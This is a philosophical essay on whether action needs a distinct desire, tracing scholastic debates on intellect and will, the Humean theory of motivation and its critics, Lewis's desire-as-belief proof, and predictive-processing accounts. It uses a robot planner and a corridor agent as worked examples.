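Aquinas also distinguishes between having an end and directing oneself to it. In *Whether it is proper to the rational nature to act for an end?* he argues that everything that acts tends towards some end, because otherwise it would have no tendency to do one thing rather than another. A human being can move herself towards an end, but an arrow tends towards a target only because an archer aimed it, so we can explain where it lands without attributing a desire to it. In *That every Agent acts to some End*, Aquinas says the target is the end of both the archer and the arrow's path.

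He uses the same comparison in the Fifth Way, one of his arguments for God's existence. As *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way* reconstructs it, things without intelligence regularly act in ways that lead to the best result. They can't do so by chance, and they can't aim at anything by themselves, so something intelligent must direct them as an archer directs an arrow.

Animals are a more difficult case because they perceive the things they pursue. But Aquinas says that they too are directed by another, because they can't grasp what an end is or direct anything towards one. A sheep judges that a wolf is harmful, but nature implanted that judgement, and the sheep isn't free to reconsider it. A human can think about what makes things good in general and use that to judge whether a particular thing is worth pursuing.

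Aquinas holds that the sheep has an appetite. Although the sheep did not choose its fear of wolves, the fear is still its own. So on his principles, an engineer's choice of a robot's goal doesn't show that the robot lacks an appetite for it.

The sheep differs from the arrow in two other ways. Its inclination follows from its nature, whereas an arrow has no tendency towards one target over another until someone shoots it. The sheep also responds to what it perceives. If the wolf circles round, the sheep runs a different way, but an arrow in flight can't follow a moving target. RoboJEPA responds to what its camera shows, as the sheep responds to the wolf, but like the arrow it has no tendency towards any particular goal until someone gives it one.

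### Whether a judgement is enough to move the will

Suppose someone has compared two jobs and concluded that, all things considered, she should accept the first one today. The scholastics disagreed about whether anything more must happen before she wills to accept it. *Intellectualists* thought the judgement, or the object as she judges it, determines what she wills. *Voluntarists* thought she could still will to accept the job or not.

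Both sides could find support in Aquinas. He distinguishes whether a power acts from what it acts on. For example, sight is sometimes active and sometimes not, and when it is active it may see white or black. He says the intellect determines what the will wants by presenting an object to it, while the will moves the other powers to act, including the intellect, as the leader of an army moves his captains. Deliberation therefore depends partly on the will, since a person has to keep thinking about a question to reach an answer.

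Aquinas also denies that ordinary goods compel the will. In *Of The Manner In Which The Will Is Moved* he says the will is naturally fixed on good in general, not on any particular good. Every particular good lacks something, so reason can always find grounds to reject it. For example, the new job may pay well but require a long commute. Only perfect happiness leaves nothing to object to. This explains how someone can keep deliberating, but not whether she can refuse once she has finished.

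In *Knowing and Willing in Aquinas*, Robidoux thinks that Aquinas changed his mind about what moves the will. Following the theologian Bernard Lonergan, he finds that the early writings tend to treat the will as passive and moved by the apprehended object, while in later works the intellect supplies the object and the will moves itself on the basis of ends it already has. If Robidoux is right, it is misleading to call Aquinas simply an intellectualist.

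Godfrey of Fontaines, who taught theology at Paris until about 1303 or 1304 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Godfrey of Fontaines*, took a much firmer position. Hoffmann (2020) classes him as a strict intellectualist, for whom the known object alone causes the will's act. Godfrey relied on the principle that whatever moves is moved by something else, which rules out a will that moves itself. His view explains why the woman accepts this job rather than the other, but it makes weakness of will harder to explain. If the object as judged always determines the act, the man who stays at the party must have judged at that moment that staying was better, even if he would deny it.

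Henry of Ghent, another Paris theologian, gave the known object a smaller role. He called it a *sine qua non* cause, a condition that the act of will requires but that doesn't produce the act. Similarly, someone must open a shutter for sunlight to enter a dark room, but the sun produces the light.

*Giles of Rome, Henry of Ghent, and Godfrey of Fontaines on Whether to See God Is to Love Him* examines an extreme case in which the two positions have different consequences. All three theologians believed that, in the ordinary course of events, anyone who sees God will also love him. Henry and Giles held that God could, by his absolute power, bring about the vision without the love, but Godfrey denied it. The case removes the usual explanations for knowing something good and not wanting it, such as distraction, ignorance or a competing attraction. If vision without love is still possible, then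 even perfect knowledge of a perfect good is distinct from wanting it. But the case can't decide between the two positions, because each theologian's verdict depends on what he already thinks about causes.

Hoffmann also describes two attempts at compromise. Giles of Rome agreed that the known object causes the will's act but thought the will controls which aspects of the object have this effect. The woman could accept the job by letting the salary count and disregarding the commute. John of Morrovalle held that the will moves itself, and that the known object only gives it a disposition towards one choice. Godfrey rejected both. Giles's proposal seems to leave the question unanswered, because something must still explain why the will lets one aspect count and not the other.

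The Franciscan John Duns Scotus, who became a priest in 1291 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus*, gave the will more independence. In the *Ordinatio*, he argues that the will does not have to enjoy its ultimate end when the intellect presents it. He considers the opposing argument that an end present to the will should move it as reliably as fire heats whatever is near it when nothing gets in the way. He rejects the comparison because a natural cause acts as much as it can whenever it can, while the will can hold back. He thought a person cannot hate happiness but can refrain from willing it, even with it clearly in view.

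Scotus also divided the will's inclinations in two, using terms from the eleventh-century theologian Anselm of Canterbury. The *affection for advantage* inclines a person towards what benefits her, and the *affection for justice* towards what is right for its own sake. Dowd, in *And Thy Neighbor as Thyself*, largely equates Anselm's pair with egoistic and moral motivation, and adds that Scotus altered the account. Hare (2000), in *Scotus on Morality and Nature*, says that for Scotus every act of will stems from one affection or the other. Scholars still disagree about the role of the two affections in his ethics.

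A thought experiment that Scotus took from Anselm shows why he wanted both affections. In it, an angel has a full intellect but only the affection for advantage. It would understand what benefits it and could not help wanting that as strongly as possible. Scotus thought this angel would have an intellectual appetite without freedom, so its desires would be much like an animal's but guided by better information. An appetite may therefore respond to everything the intellect knows and still be unable to hold back from its own advantage, whereas Aquinas kept these two capacities close together.

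Thomists replied that Scotus had made choice unintelligible. *The Angelic Will*, a chapter of Thomist commentary, restates their principle that nobody can will anything without first judging it better here and now. It adds that Francisco Suárez, who followed Scotus on this point, never explained how a free choice could arise without direction from the intellect. This objection has some force, because the choices of a will that can ignore every reason look a lot like chance. But *voluntarist* may be a poor label for Scotus. *Duns Escoto y la voluntad* argues that the label overemphasizes self-determination and hides how rational he thought the will was.

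William of Ockham, a Franciscan of the next generation, questioned whether intellect and will were two powers at all. Scotus had already held that they are one thing in reality, though they differ in definition. Ockham dropped that difference too. He argued that there is one soul, which we call "intellect" because it can understand and "will" because it can will. In his view, different acts don't require different powers, so Aquinas's principle about aspects adds powers needlessly.

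Ockham treated understanding a thing and wanting it as really distinct acts, and he thought a person could reject what reason judged best, and even happiness. On this view, the man who decides to leave the party but stays needs no second faculty to overrule the first, because the same soul makes the judgement and fails to act on it.

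## The belief and desire account of action, and its critics

David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reasoning cannot start or stop an action without help from a passion, his word for desires, aversions and emotions. Philosophers now call the view that grew out of this text the *Humean theory of motivation*. It holds that action needs both a belief and a distinct desire, so belief alone cannot motivate action.

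Hume divides reasoning into two kinds. Demonstration works out relations between ideas, as arithmetic does. A merchant adds up his debts so that he can pay them, but the total wouldn't motivate him if he didn't care about paying. Reasoning from experience works out causes and effects. It can show someone that a road leads to an inn, but he won't care about the road if he doesn't care about the inn. In Hume's account, attraction and aversion begin with the prospect of pleasure or pain, then spread to whatever reasoning identifies as its cause. Reasoning directs the impulse but does not produce it. The agent in the corridor is in a similar position when both rooms score 1, since it can predict where each direction will probably lead but has no basis for choosing.

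Hume's argument covers only the kinds of reasoning he lists, logic and causal reasoning. Aquinas thought that the practical intellect also presents things as good. If reason can discover that an inn is worth visiting, it may motivate us to go, even though logic and causal knowledge leave us indifferent.

Hume also infers that reason can't resist a passion, because only a contrary impulse could do that. When someone seems to control his anger by reasoning, Hume thinks a *calm passion* is opposing it, such as kindness to children or a general appetite for good. Calm passions produce so little feeling that people mistake them for reason. This protects Hume's theory from counterexamples much as "wish" protected Aristotle's.

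Hume also argues that a passion represents nothing, so it can't be false and can't conflict with reason. He claims that his anger, like his height, doesn't refer to anything else. But people are usually angry about something, and a desire for rain is about rain just as a belief that it is raining is. Modern Humeans therefore tend to distinguish beliefs from desires by how each relates to what it represents.

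### Two lists

Elizabeth Anscombe supplied the standard illustration in *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys, so the two lists could contain the same words. If the shopper's list includes butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't put it right by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. If the detective's record includes butter and the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should correct the word.

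Philosophers call this contrast *direction of fit*. Beliefs should change to match the world, like the detective's record, while desires call for changing the world to match them, like the shopping list. RoboJEPA uses its distance measure in both directions, in training to adjust its predictions to fit the world and in planning to choose actions that make the world fit a photograph.

Anscombe also wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". She was distinguishing wanting from idle wishing, and she added that only a creature with sensation can try to get something, since it has to know the thing is there. But trying to get something may not be enough for wanting it. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, recalls her example of someone who announces that he wants a pin, receives one, says that his wish is gratified and puts the pin down.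 He tried to get the pin, but it is hard to see what he wanted it for, or whether "want" is the right word.

### Davidson's pair

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson proposed that a person who acts for a reason has a *pro-attitude* towards actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will do it. The light also alerts a burglar outside, but the man has no reason to alert the burglar because he doesn't know the burglar is there.

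Having a desire and a belief that would justify an action isn't enough to explain it. Someone may want coffee and also want to see a friend who works in the café, but go there only for the coffee. Davidson concluded that a reason explains an action only if it causes the action. He later showed that causation isn't sufficient either, using the example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and believes that letting go would rid him of it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he didn't let go for a reason.

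"Pro-attitude" is a broad term. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, take it to cover admiration, preference and esteem, and also judgements that an action is reasonable or dutiful. So Davidson's account requires something that favours the action, but this could be a judgement.

### Smith's argument

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith (1987) tried to rule out that possibility. His subject is motivating reasons, which explain what someone does, as opposed to normative reasons, which justify it. Holton gives the example of a woman standing on a man's foot. She has a normative reason to get off, but her motivating reason for staying is that she wants to hurt him and believes that this hurts. According to Smith, every motivating reason consists of a desire for some result and a belief that the action will produce it.

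His argument has three premises:

1. Having a motivating reason is, among other things, having a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit.
3. Being in a state that the world must fit is desiring.

It follows that every motivating reason includes a desire. The first premise fits most ordinary action. Someone who tears up a letter in anger may have no further goal, but a Humean can count tearing it up as a goal. The second premise draws on Anscombe's contrast. Believing that a cup is upright doesn't give anyone the goal of keeping it upright, because if the cup falls, the belief should change to match.

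The argument depends most on its third premise. Hopes and wishes also seem to be states that the world must fit, but they aren't exactly desires. Smith responds by restating the theory in terms of pro-attitudes. Holton warns that this could make it trivial, because if anything that gets a person to act counts as a pro-attitude, every action involves one by definition. He mentions intentions, which move people to act but are under their control in a way that desires are not. He also describes a man who compulsively switches on every radio he finds and takes no pleasure in it. We would hesitate to say that the man wants the radios on. To make the theory substantial, a Humean needs a way to identify desires other than by the actions they produce.

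### Whether fit is a norm or a disposition

Smith distinguishes beliefs from desires by what each tends to do. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes the version in his later book, where a belief that p tends to disappear when its owner has a perception with the content that not p. A desire that p tends to survive such a perception and disposes its owner to bring p about. A desire in this sense need not feel like anything, so a calm passion counts if it has these effects.

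Sobel and Copp offer several counterexamples to Smith's test. An experienced driver on a hot day sees what looks like a puddle ahead but still believes that the road is dry. No appearance would shake Jim's belief that 2 + 2 = 4. Sue roots for the San Francisco 49ers until they start losing, then switches to another team, so her desire disappears just when the test predicts that it will last.

Smith offered the test as a rough one, so he can allow exceptions, but the driver's case is harder to accommodate. Her belief survives because she judges the appearance to be misleading. The test could be limited to perceptions that the person accepts as accurate, but accepting a perception as accurate is already believing something, so the test would be using belief to explain what belief is.

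One response treats direction of fit as a norm about what ought to change, rather than a causal fact about what does. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) defends such an account, and Anscombe's talk of mistakes suggests one too. A normative account deals easily with Sue, who makes no error by wanting a losing team to win, and with stubborn believers, whose beliefs ought to change even if they don't. Sobel and Copp object that we would still have to say why a belief can be true while a desire can only be satisfied, which is much of what direction of fit was supposed to explain.

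A norm also doesn't make anyone act. An order has the same direction of fit as a desire, because the soldier's behaviour should change to match it, but soldiers sometimes ignore orders. If Smith's second premise is about whether a state should match the world or the world should match the state, it may be true without explaining what makes a person act. If it is about dispositions, it does bear on motivation, but an opponent can ask why a belief couldn't have the same disposition. Someone's belief that it would be good to feed the neighbour's cat might respond to evidence about what is good and also dispose her to feed the cat.

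In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith, Philip Pettit judged that Smith's arguments did not settle the central issue in the Humeans' favour. That still seems right. Smith makes it very plausible that an agent with a goal is in a state that favours an outcome, but he doesn't show that this state can't be a belief.

### Desires that come from reasons

Thomas Nagel accepts that a desire accompanies every intentional action but doubts that the desire always explains the action. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he observes that hunger simply comes over a person, while the desire to shop for groceries may come from finding nothing appetising in the refrigerator. He thinks a reason can sometimes produce a desire without relying on an earlier desire. Suppose a woman books a dentist's appointment because she believes that her tooth will otherwise hurt next month.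 On Nagel's view, the prospect of future pain gives her a reason now, and she wants the appointment because she recognises that reason.

A Humean will look for an earlier desire. The shopper was already hungry, and the woman presumably already wanted to avoid pain, including next month's. Neil Sinhababu generalizes this reply to the principle that reasoning can change someone's desires only if one of its starting points is a desire. Nagel can answer that a person who cared nothing about next month's pain would be making a mistake, not just showing unusual tastes.

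Smith can agree that it is a mistake, since he allows that rationality may require people with certain beliefs to have certain desires. The disagreement is then about where the woman's desire came from. Even if Nagel is right about that, the woman has a desire by the time she picks up the phone, so the case counts more against Sinhababu's principle than against the claim that action needs a desire.

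### Ways of seeing

John McDowell, in *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978), argues that a person's view of a situation can be enough to explain what she does. Suppose two guests at a party notice a newcomer standing alone, and only one goes over to talk to her. A Humean would naturally say that the guests have the same beliefs but different desires, whereas McDowell would say that they see the situation differently. On his account, the guest who stays put may know that the newcomer is alone and even embarrassed, but he doesn't appreciate her embarrassment as the other guest does. We can say that the kind guest wanted to help, but for McDowell this only records that her view of the situation moved her.

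Humeans reply by asking whether the kind guest could see the newcomer in the same way when too dejected to care. If she could, her view of the situation wasn't enough to move her, and if she couldn't, her "way of seeing" may include a desire. McDowell can say that dejection clouds her view, but then every failure to act would count as a failure to see clearly. This would protect his theory from counterexamples in the same way that calm passions protected Hume's.

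Jonathan Dancy goes further in *Moral Reasons* (1993), proposing that two beliefs can motivate an action, one about how things are and one about how they would be if the action succeeded. Desire is then the state of being moved by the difference, not a further cause. A world model supplies something like both representations, but RoboJEPA can predict the cup knocked over as easily as the cup grasped. The Humean will say that a desire has to select one of these outcomes. Dancy would say that a person also understands why one of them is worth bringing about, so the dispute is then over beliefs about what is good or what there is reason to do.

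Dancy has a separate objection to treating reasons as mental states. His 1990s essay *Why There Is Really No Such Thing as the Theory of Motivation* argues that people must be able to act for good reasons. The good reason for helping the newcomer is a fact about her, that she is miserable. If the guest's motivating reason were always the guest's own belief and desire, the guest could never act for that good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* suggests a Humean reply by distinguishing the reasons that guide an agent from the reasons that explain what she does. A Humean can grant that the newcomer's misery guided the guest and still hold that the explanation includes a desire. When a man runs from a fire he only imagines, for example, the explanation has to mention his state of mind because there is no fire to explain his running.

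### States that are both

Some philosophers suggest that one state can be both a belief and a desire, and call it a "besire". Moral judgements are the usual candidates. Someone who judges that racism is wrong seems both to believe something and to be disposed to do something about racism.

Smith argued that besires are incoherent, because the same state would have to both give way to contrary evidence and survive it. Holton points out that the two directions of fit concern different things, so one state could have both. The judgement that racism is wrong should give way to evidence that racism isn't wrong, but it disposes people to reduce the amount of racism, not to make it true that racism is wrong. Holton thinks Smith is left with the argument that besires explain nothing that a belief and a desire don't, so we should do without them. It isn't obvious that this argument favours the Humean,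 who has fewer kinds of state but needs two of them for each action.

Ruth Millikan's *On Reading Signs* (2004) gives a more modest example, in which a bee watches another bee's dance and acquires a single inner state that both represents where the nectar is and guides its flight there. The bee doesn't need to combine a belief about nectar with a desire for it. But the bee follows a policy rather than planning. A planner has to represent outcomes that it will reject, so its predictions can't all motivate it equally to pursue the outcomes they represent. If some motivated it more than others, those differences would amount to a ranking of the outcomes.

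### Lewis's proof

In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, David Lewis (1999) looks for a mathematical reason why a belief about what is good can't be a desire. He begins with a department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and easy to work with. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe it would be good if he got the job, and your belief seems to have overcome your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are "cold", and that you want to hire the best candidate even though you feel no enthusiasm about it. His opponent can accept this and say that the cold desire is simply your belief about what would be good.

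To test that idea, Lewis used *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Let A be the claim that Meane gets the job, and Å (pronounced "A-halo") the claim that his getting it would be good. C stands for credence and V for desirability, also on a scale from 0 to 1. The thesis he called "Desire as Belief" is:

V(A) = C(Å)

If you are 70% sure that hiring Meane would be good, you desire it to degree 0.7. Lewis adds two assumptions. The first is that a rational person updates by Bayes' rule, ruling out the possibilities that new evidence excludes and scaling up the rest in proportion. The second, *Invariance*, is that learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is.

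If you learn that Meane has the job, V(A) stays the same by Invariance. Your credence in Å becomes C(Å | A) by Bayes' rule, which is your earlier credence in Å supposing A is true. The thesis must hold both before and after you learn this, so C(Å) = V(A) = C(Å | A). Hearing that Meane got the job must therefore never change how confident you are that hiring him would be good.

That can be true at one moment and false after you learn something else. Suppose you start with no idea about either question, and then the head of department, who knows both answers, tells you only that the last possibility in this table is false:

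| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and that would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and that would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, though that would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, and that would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

At first C(Å) and C(Å | A) are both 1/2. After the news, C(Å) is 2/3, but C(Å | A) is still 1/2, because the ratio between the probabilities of the first two rows hasn't changed. The thesis now sets your desire for Meane's appointment at 2/3. If you then hear that he has been appointed, the thesis requires your desire to fall to 1/2, but Invariance requires it to stay at 2/3. Lewis kept Bayes' rule and rejected the thesis. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) argues that requiring only rough equality doesn't help much, because updates can make the two sides of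 the equation very different.

### Ways round the proof

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), by Bradley and Stefánsson, rejects Invariance. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which is usually interpreted as measuring how welcome the news of A would be. Something you already know isn't news, so as you become certain of A, its desirability approaches that of an empty truth such as "Meane will get the job or he won't". Invariance seems more plausible for valuing than for wanting, since someone who gets a job may stop wanting to get it but still value having it. Rejecting Invariance doesn't save the simple thesis, because Bradley and Stefánsson have a different argument that refutes every version with only two levels of goodness. They defend versions with more levels, provided that the content of a claim like Å can vary.

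Huw Price instead changed the equation to V(A) = C(Å | A). The proof doesn't apply to this version, and in the table the conditional credence stays at 1/2. Lewis replied that it amounts to V(A) = C(G | A), where G is the claim that something objectively good happens. He didn't try to refute that view, but he thought it was much stronger than his opponent needed, because it implies that rational people with the same initial credences and evidence would all want the same things. Campbell (2017) answers in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that G could be a different claim for different people.

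Campbell also argues that the original thesis implies that C(Å) is a conditional credence, the credence that something good happens given A. If so, nobody who satisfies the thesis could have the credences in the table, and Lewis's proof assumes what it should prove. This reply conflicts with Lewis's earlier argument that no ordinary claim can have a probability that always matches a conditional one. Campbell regards those earlier results as controversial, but the table looks like an ordinary state of uncertainty, and it would be surprising if the thesis ruled it out.

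Hájek and Pettit let the meaning of "good" depend partly on the agent's state of mind. When the agent's credences change, Å may then become a different claim, so the two sides of the equation can stay equal. Lewis thought this too easy, since one can nearly always find some claim with the right credence. Hájek and Pettit answer that several ethical theories treat goodness as relative in this way for independent reasons. That answer helps people who hold those theories, but not people who think goodness doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind.

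Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, holds that a rational person desires A to the degree of A's expected goodness, rather than to the degree of their credence that A is good. If hiring Meane is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2, a rational person desires it to degree 6. Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this. But Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, shows that Broome's principle and three other reasonable conditions can all hold only in trivial cases.

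Given his assumptions, Lewis's proof therefore rules out one equation but not several closely related ones. The proof also concerns what a rational person's desires should be, not directly what moves people. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that a Humean could accept that a rational person's desires match her beliefs about what is good and still hold that the desires are separate states from the beliefs.

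### A ranking made of predictions

The corridor agent shows that the surviving equations establish little about a planner. If warm scores 1 and cold scores 0, the expected score of going left is 0.9, the same as the predicted probability of a warm room. This is the equation V(A) = C(G | A), where G is "the room is warm". An engineer could remove the table of scores and have the agent choose whichever direction has the highest predicted probability of warmth. The agent would then rank directions using only predictions, and Lewis's proof does not rule this out.

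The engineer could also have the agent choose the direction with the lowest probability of warmth, and the same predictions would then lead it to turn right. A Humean will say that whatever makes the agent choose the highest probability plays the role of its desire for warmth. McDowell and Dancy can reply that warmth is a neutral property, and that a rational agent who understood that one of the rooms was good would need nothing further to motivate it. Relabelling the output "good" wouldn't test their reply, because the search could still minimise that number as easily as maximise it, and they would deny that such a number amounts to understanding that anything is good. Both sides accept that an agent choosing between the rooms must favour one of them, but they disagree about whether a belief alone could ever be enough for that.

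## Attempts to replace desire with prediction

Some neuroscientists and philosophers think that an agent needs no desires because predictions can produce its actions instead. Their theory, *predictive processing*, holds that the brain constantly predicts the signals that the senses will deliver and compares its predictions with the signals that arrive. The brain can reduce the difference, called the *prediction error*, by revising the prediction or by moving the body until the signals match it. The theory explains perception in the first way and action in the second. To raise an arm, for example, the brain predicts the sensations of an arm that is already up, and reflexes move the arm until those sensations arrive.

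The philosopher Andy Clark, a leading defender of the theory, extends this account to desire. In a passage quoted in *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020), he describes his desire for water as "a prediction that I am drinking a glass of water now". In Anscombe's example, this would be like the shopper and the detective sharing a single list, where a mismatch could be corrected by changing either the list or the shopping.

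But a thirsty person could also remove the error by no longer predicting that she is drinking, which would be easier than finding water. Defenders respond by appealing to *precision*, the weight that the brain gives a prediction relative to incoming evidence. On their account, the brain predicts a full stomach and a body temperature of about 37°C with such high precision that incoming evidence doesn't change these predictions. When someone hasn't eaten all day, the error therefore persists until she eats. Junker and colleagues call this version *optimistic* predictive processing, because its agents confidently expect what is good for them.

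An agent must get these expectations from somewhere. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009) describes a simulated agent that learned without reward. According to Junker and colleagues, the researchers first showed it the correct sequence of events while it was unable to act. Once it could act, it moved in ways that reproduced the sequence. If the researchers had shown it a failure instead, it would presumably have reproduced the failure.

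### The dark room

An agent whose only aim is to minimise prediction error should, it seems, find a dark, silent room and stay there. Hunger wouldn't necessarily drive it out. Klein points out in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) that he could lie in such a room and correctly predict that he would get hungrier and then die.

Defenders reply that the room's surprise depends on the agent's model. They define the surprise of an observation o under a model m as −ln p(o | m). Darkness therefore has a surprise of about 0.01 if the model gives it a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* holds that people have prior beliefs, some of them innate, that make a long stay in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might expect to spend long periods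 in one.

This reply explains why people leave the room. But a person and a bat might predict what happens there equally well, and only the person would leave. The difference comes from expectations that neither learned from the room, and those expectations rank staying above or below leaving.

Sun and Firestone worry that such expectations could explain anything. If people leave dark rooms because they predict they won't stay, perhaps they dance because they predict they won't keep still. Sun and Firestone compare this to a dispute over the psychologist B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that people do many things that nobody rewards, such as talking to themselves. Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves, and Chomsky replied that "reinforcement" then no longer explained anything.

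In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark respond that desires are open to the same complaint, since saying that people give to charity because they want to act charitably doesn't explain much either. They think their theory can do better because it describes how people acquire goals, for example by forming habits or adopting the expectations of parents and friends. They are right about desires inferred only from the actions they are supposed to explain. But expectations inferred that way have the same problem, so a useful theory has to specify in advance which expectations a person has.

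Sun and Firestone's *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) describes a "Homeostatic Room", where a drip and a thermostat keep the body in exactly the state it expects. Most people would still want to leave, which a theory that specifies only expectations about the body doesn't explain. Defenders of the theory can add expectations of seeing friends and going on hikes, but the expectations then start to look like a list of the person's desires. An ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation, while someone else's might be a feast, so we need to know what people want before we can say which of their predictions are optimistic.

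*The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, which defends the broader theory, also rejects this use of "optimism", since an agent whose model made dark rooms normal would seek them out in the same way. Dropping the word avoids the circularity but doesn't explain why people act to make some predictions come true and not others.

For example, someone going out for the evening may predict that she will drink too much, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to watch how much she drinks. If her prediction worked like the prediction of a full stomach, it would make her drink more. A defender could say that her brain also predicts, with higher precision, that she will stay sober. She would then have one prediction about what is likely to happen and another that guides her precautions, which is very close to having a belief and a desire.

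### Klein's dilemma

Klein's *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021) develops a related objection, drawing on Lewis's view that any values can go with any credences. Junker and colleagues explain it using the prediction "When I am thirsty, I drink water". If evidence can change this prediction, a long period of thirst without water will count against it, and the person may give up the prediction rather than look for water. If evidence can't change it, she will drink even after she learns that the water is contaminated.

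One could add exceptions to the prediction, such as "unless the water is contaminated, or I am fasting, or I am on hunger strike". Sun and Firestone reply that nobody is born knowing about fasting rituals, and that with enough exceptions the prediction would only describe what people do. Klein thinks a Humean can explain the case more easily by saying that the person changes her desires and keeps her other beliefs. The person may not even need to change her basic desires, because she can still want to quench her thirst and stay well while her new belief about the water changes what she does.

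Clark answers, according to Junker and colleagues, that desires are "varying forms and time-scales of prediction", and that their relative precision determines how strongly they motivate. A long-term prediction of staying healthy could then outweigh a short-term prediction of drinking. Van de Cruys and colleagues similarly suggest that in hunger strikes, social or ideological expectations temporarily receive more precision than bodily ones. They also describe a child who sees herself as a maths whiz, finds that she isn't very good at maths and revises her expectation. In their view, her expectation began as a goal and has become more like a belief.

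This answers part of Klein's objection, because a prediction can lose its influence without being refuted. But precision now has two functions, and Yon, Heyes and Press argue in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020) that they conflict. Giving a prediction more weight means giving less to the evidence that could correct it. To reach for a mug, the brain has to predict that the hand is already there and discount signals showing that it isn't. Yet people can correct a reach when something disturbs it midway, so they must also track where the hand really is. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but doubt that this is true of every level.

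Something also has to set the precision. Junker and colleagues point out that if the person adjusts it as she sees fit, the explanation relies on the will it was meant to replace. An automatic process would avoid that problem, but if it gives "I am healthy" more weight than "I am drinking", it ranks those outcomes, so the agent still has an evaluator.

### Scoring plans by expected free energy

A newer version of predictive processing gives agents a way to compare plans. Junker and colleagues trace it to a 2015 paper by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, and call it *preference* predictive processing. It builds on *free energy*, which *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* defines as the surprise of an observation plus a penalty for inaccurate beliefs about its causes. The agent gives each plan a score, its *expected free energy*, based on the observations the plan would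 probably lead to. Plans with lower scores are better:

G(π) = D_KL[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o | C)] + E[H(P(o | s))]

Here π is a plan, o an observation and s a state of the world. Q(o | π) gives the probabilities of the observations the agent predicts if it follows the plan, and P(o | C) gives the probabilities it prefers. The first term, called *risk*, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the preferred ones. The second, called *ambiguity*, measures how uncertain the agent would still be about its observations if it knew the state, averaged over the states the plan might lead to. A plan that leads to a room with a faulty thermometer, for example, has high ambiguity.

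The distance in the first term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D_KL[Q ‖ P] = Σ Q(o) ln(Q(o) / P(o))

The divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes is measured in nats and is zero when their probabilities match. In the corridor, going left leads to the warm room with probability 0.9, and going right leads there with probability 0.2. The agent can always tell which room it is in, so the ambiguity is zero. If its preferences assign probability 0.9 to the warm room and 0.1 to the cold room, going left matches them exactly and scores 0. Going right scores 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36 nats.

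| Preferred probability of warm | Preferred probability of cold | Score, left | Score, right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.36 | Left |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.76 | 0.04 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | Right |

Reversing the preferences reverses the agent's choice, even though its predictions stay the same. The agent therefore uses the preferred probabilities to evaluate outcomes, as it used the scores for warm and cold earlier. Like the agent's predictions, they are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, but the agent doesn't use them to predict which room it will find.

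They also differ from ordinary scores. Suppose the corridor had a third door that always led to a warm room. With preferences of 0.9 for warm and 0.1 for cold, that door would score about 0.11, so the agent would go left and accept a 10% chance of cold. The agent chooses the door whose outcomes best match the preferred probabilities, even if another door is more likely to lead to a warm room. If the designer raised the preferred probability of warm to 0.999, the agent would choose the third door.

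Equal preferences don't make the agent indifferent either. When warm and cold had equal scores in the earlier example, the two directions tied, but here the agent goes right. The result of going right is harder to predict, so seeing the room removes more uncertainty, about 0.50 nats compared with 0.33. An agent with equal preferences therefore chooses the plan whose result will reveal most about which room it is in. It seeks information because of the formula for scoring plans, not because of the predictions. *Predictive processing* (Van Lieshout, Zhang and Bekkering, 2025) also divides expected free energy into an epistemic value, which concerns information, and an instrumental value.

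### Where the preferences are stored

Programs that use expected free energy usually store beliefs and preferences separately. Junker and colleagues describe three tables: table A lists the observations to expect in each state, table B lists the states that actions lead to, and table C lists the preferred observations. They imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. As it explores, it updates table A to expect blue, but table C doesn't change. It can therefore believe that it will see blue while wanting to see red. Junker and colleagues conclude that it has distinct beliefs and desires, as Hume's theory requires.

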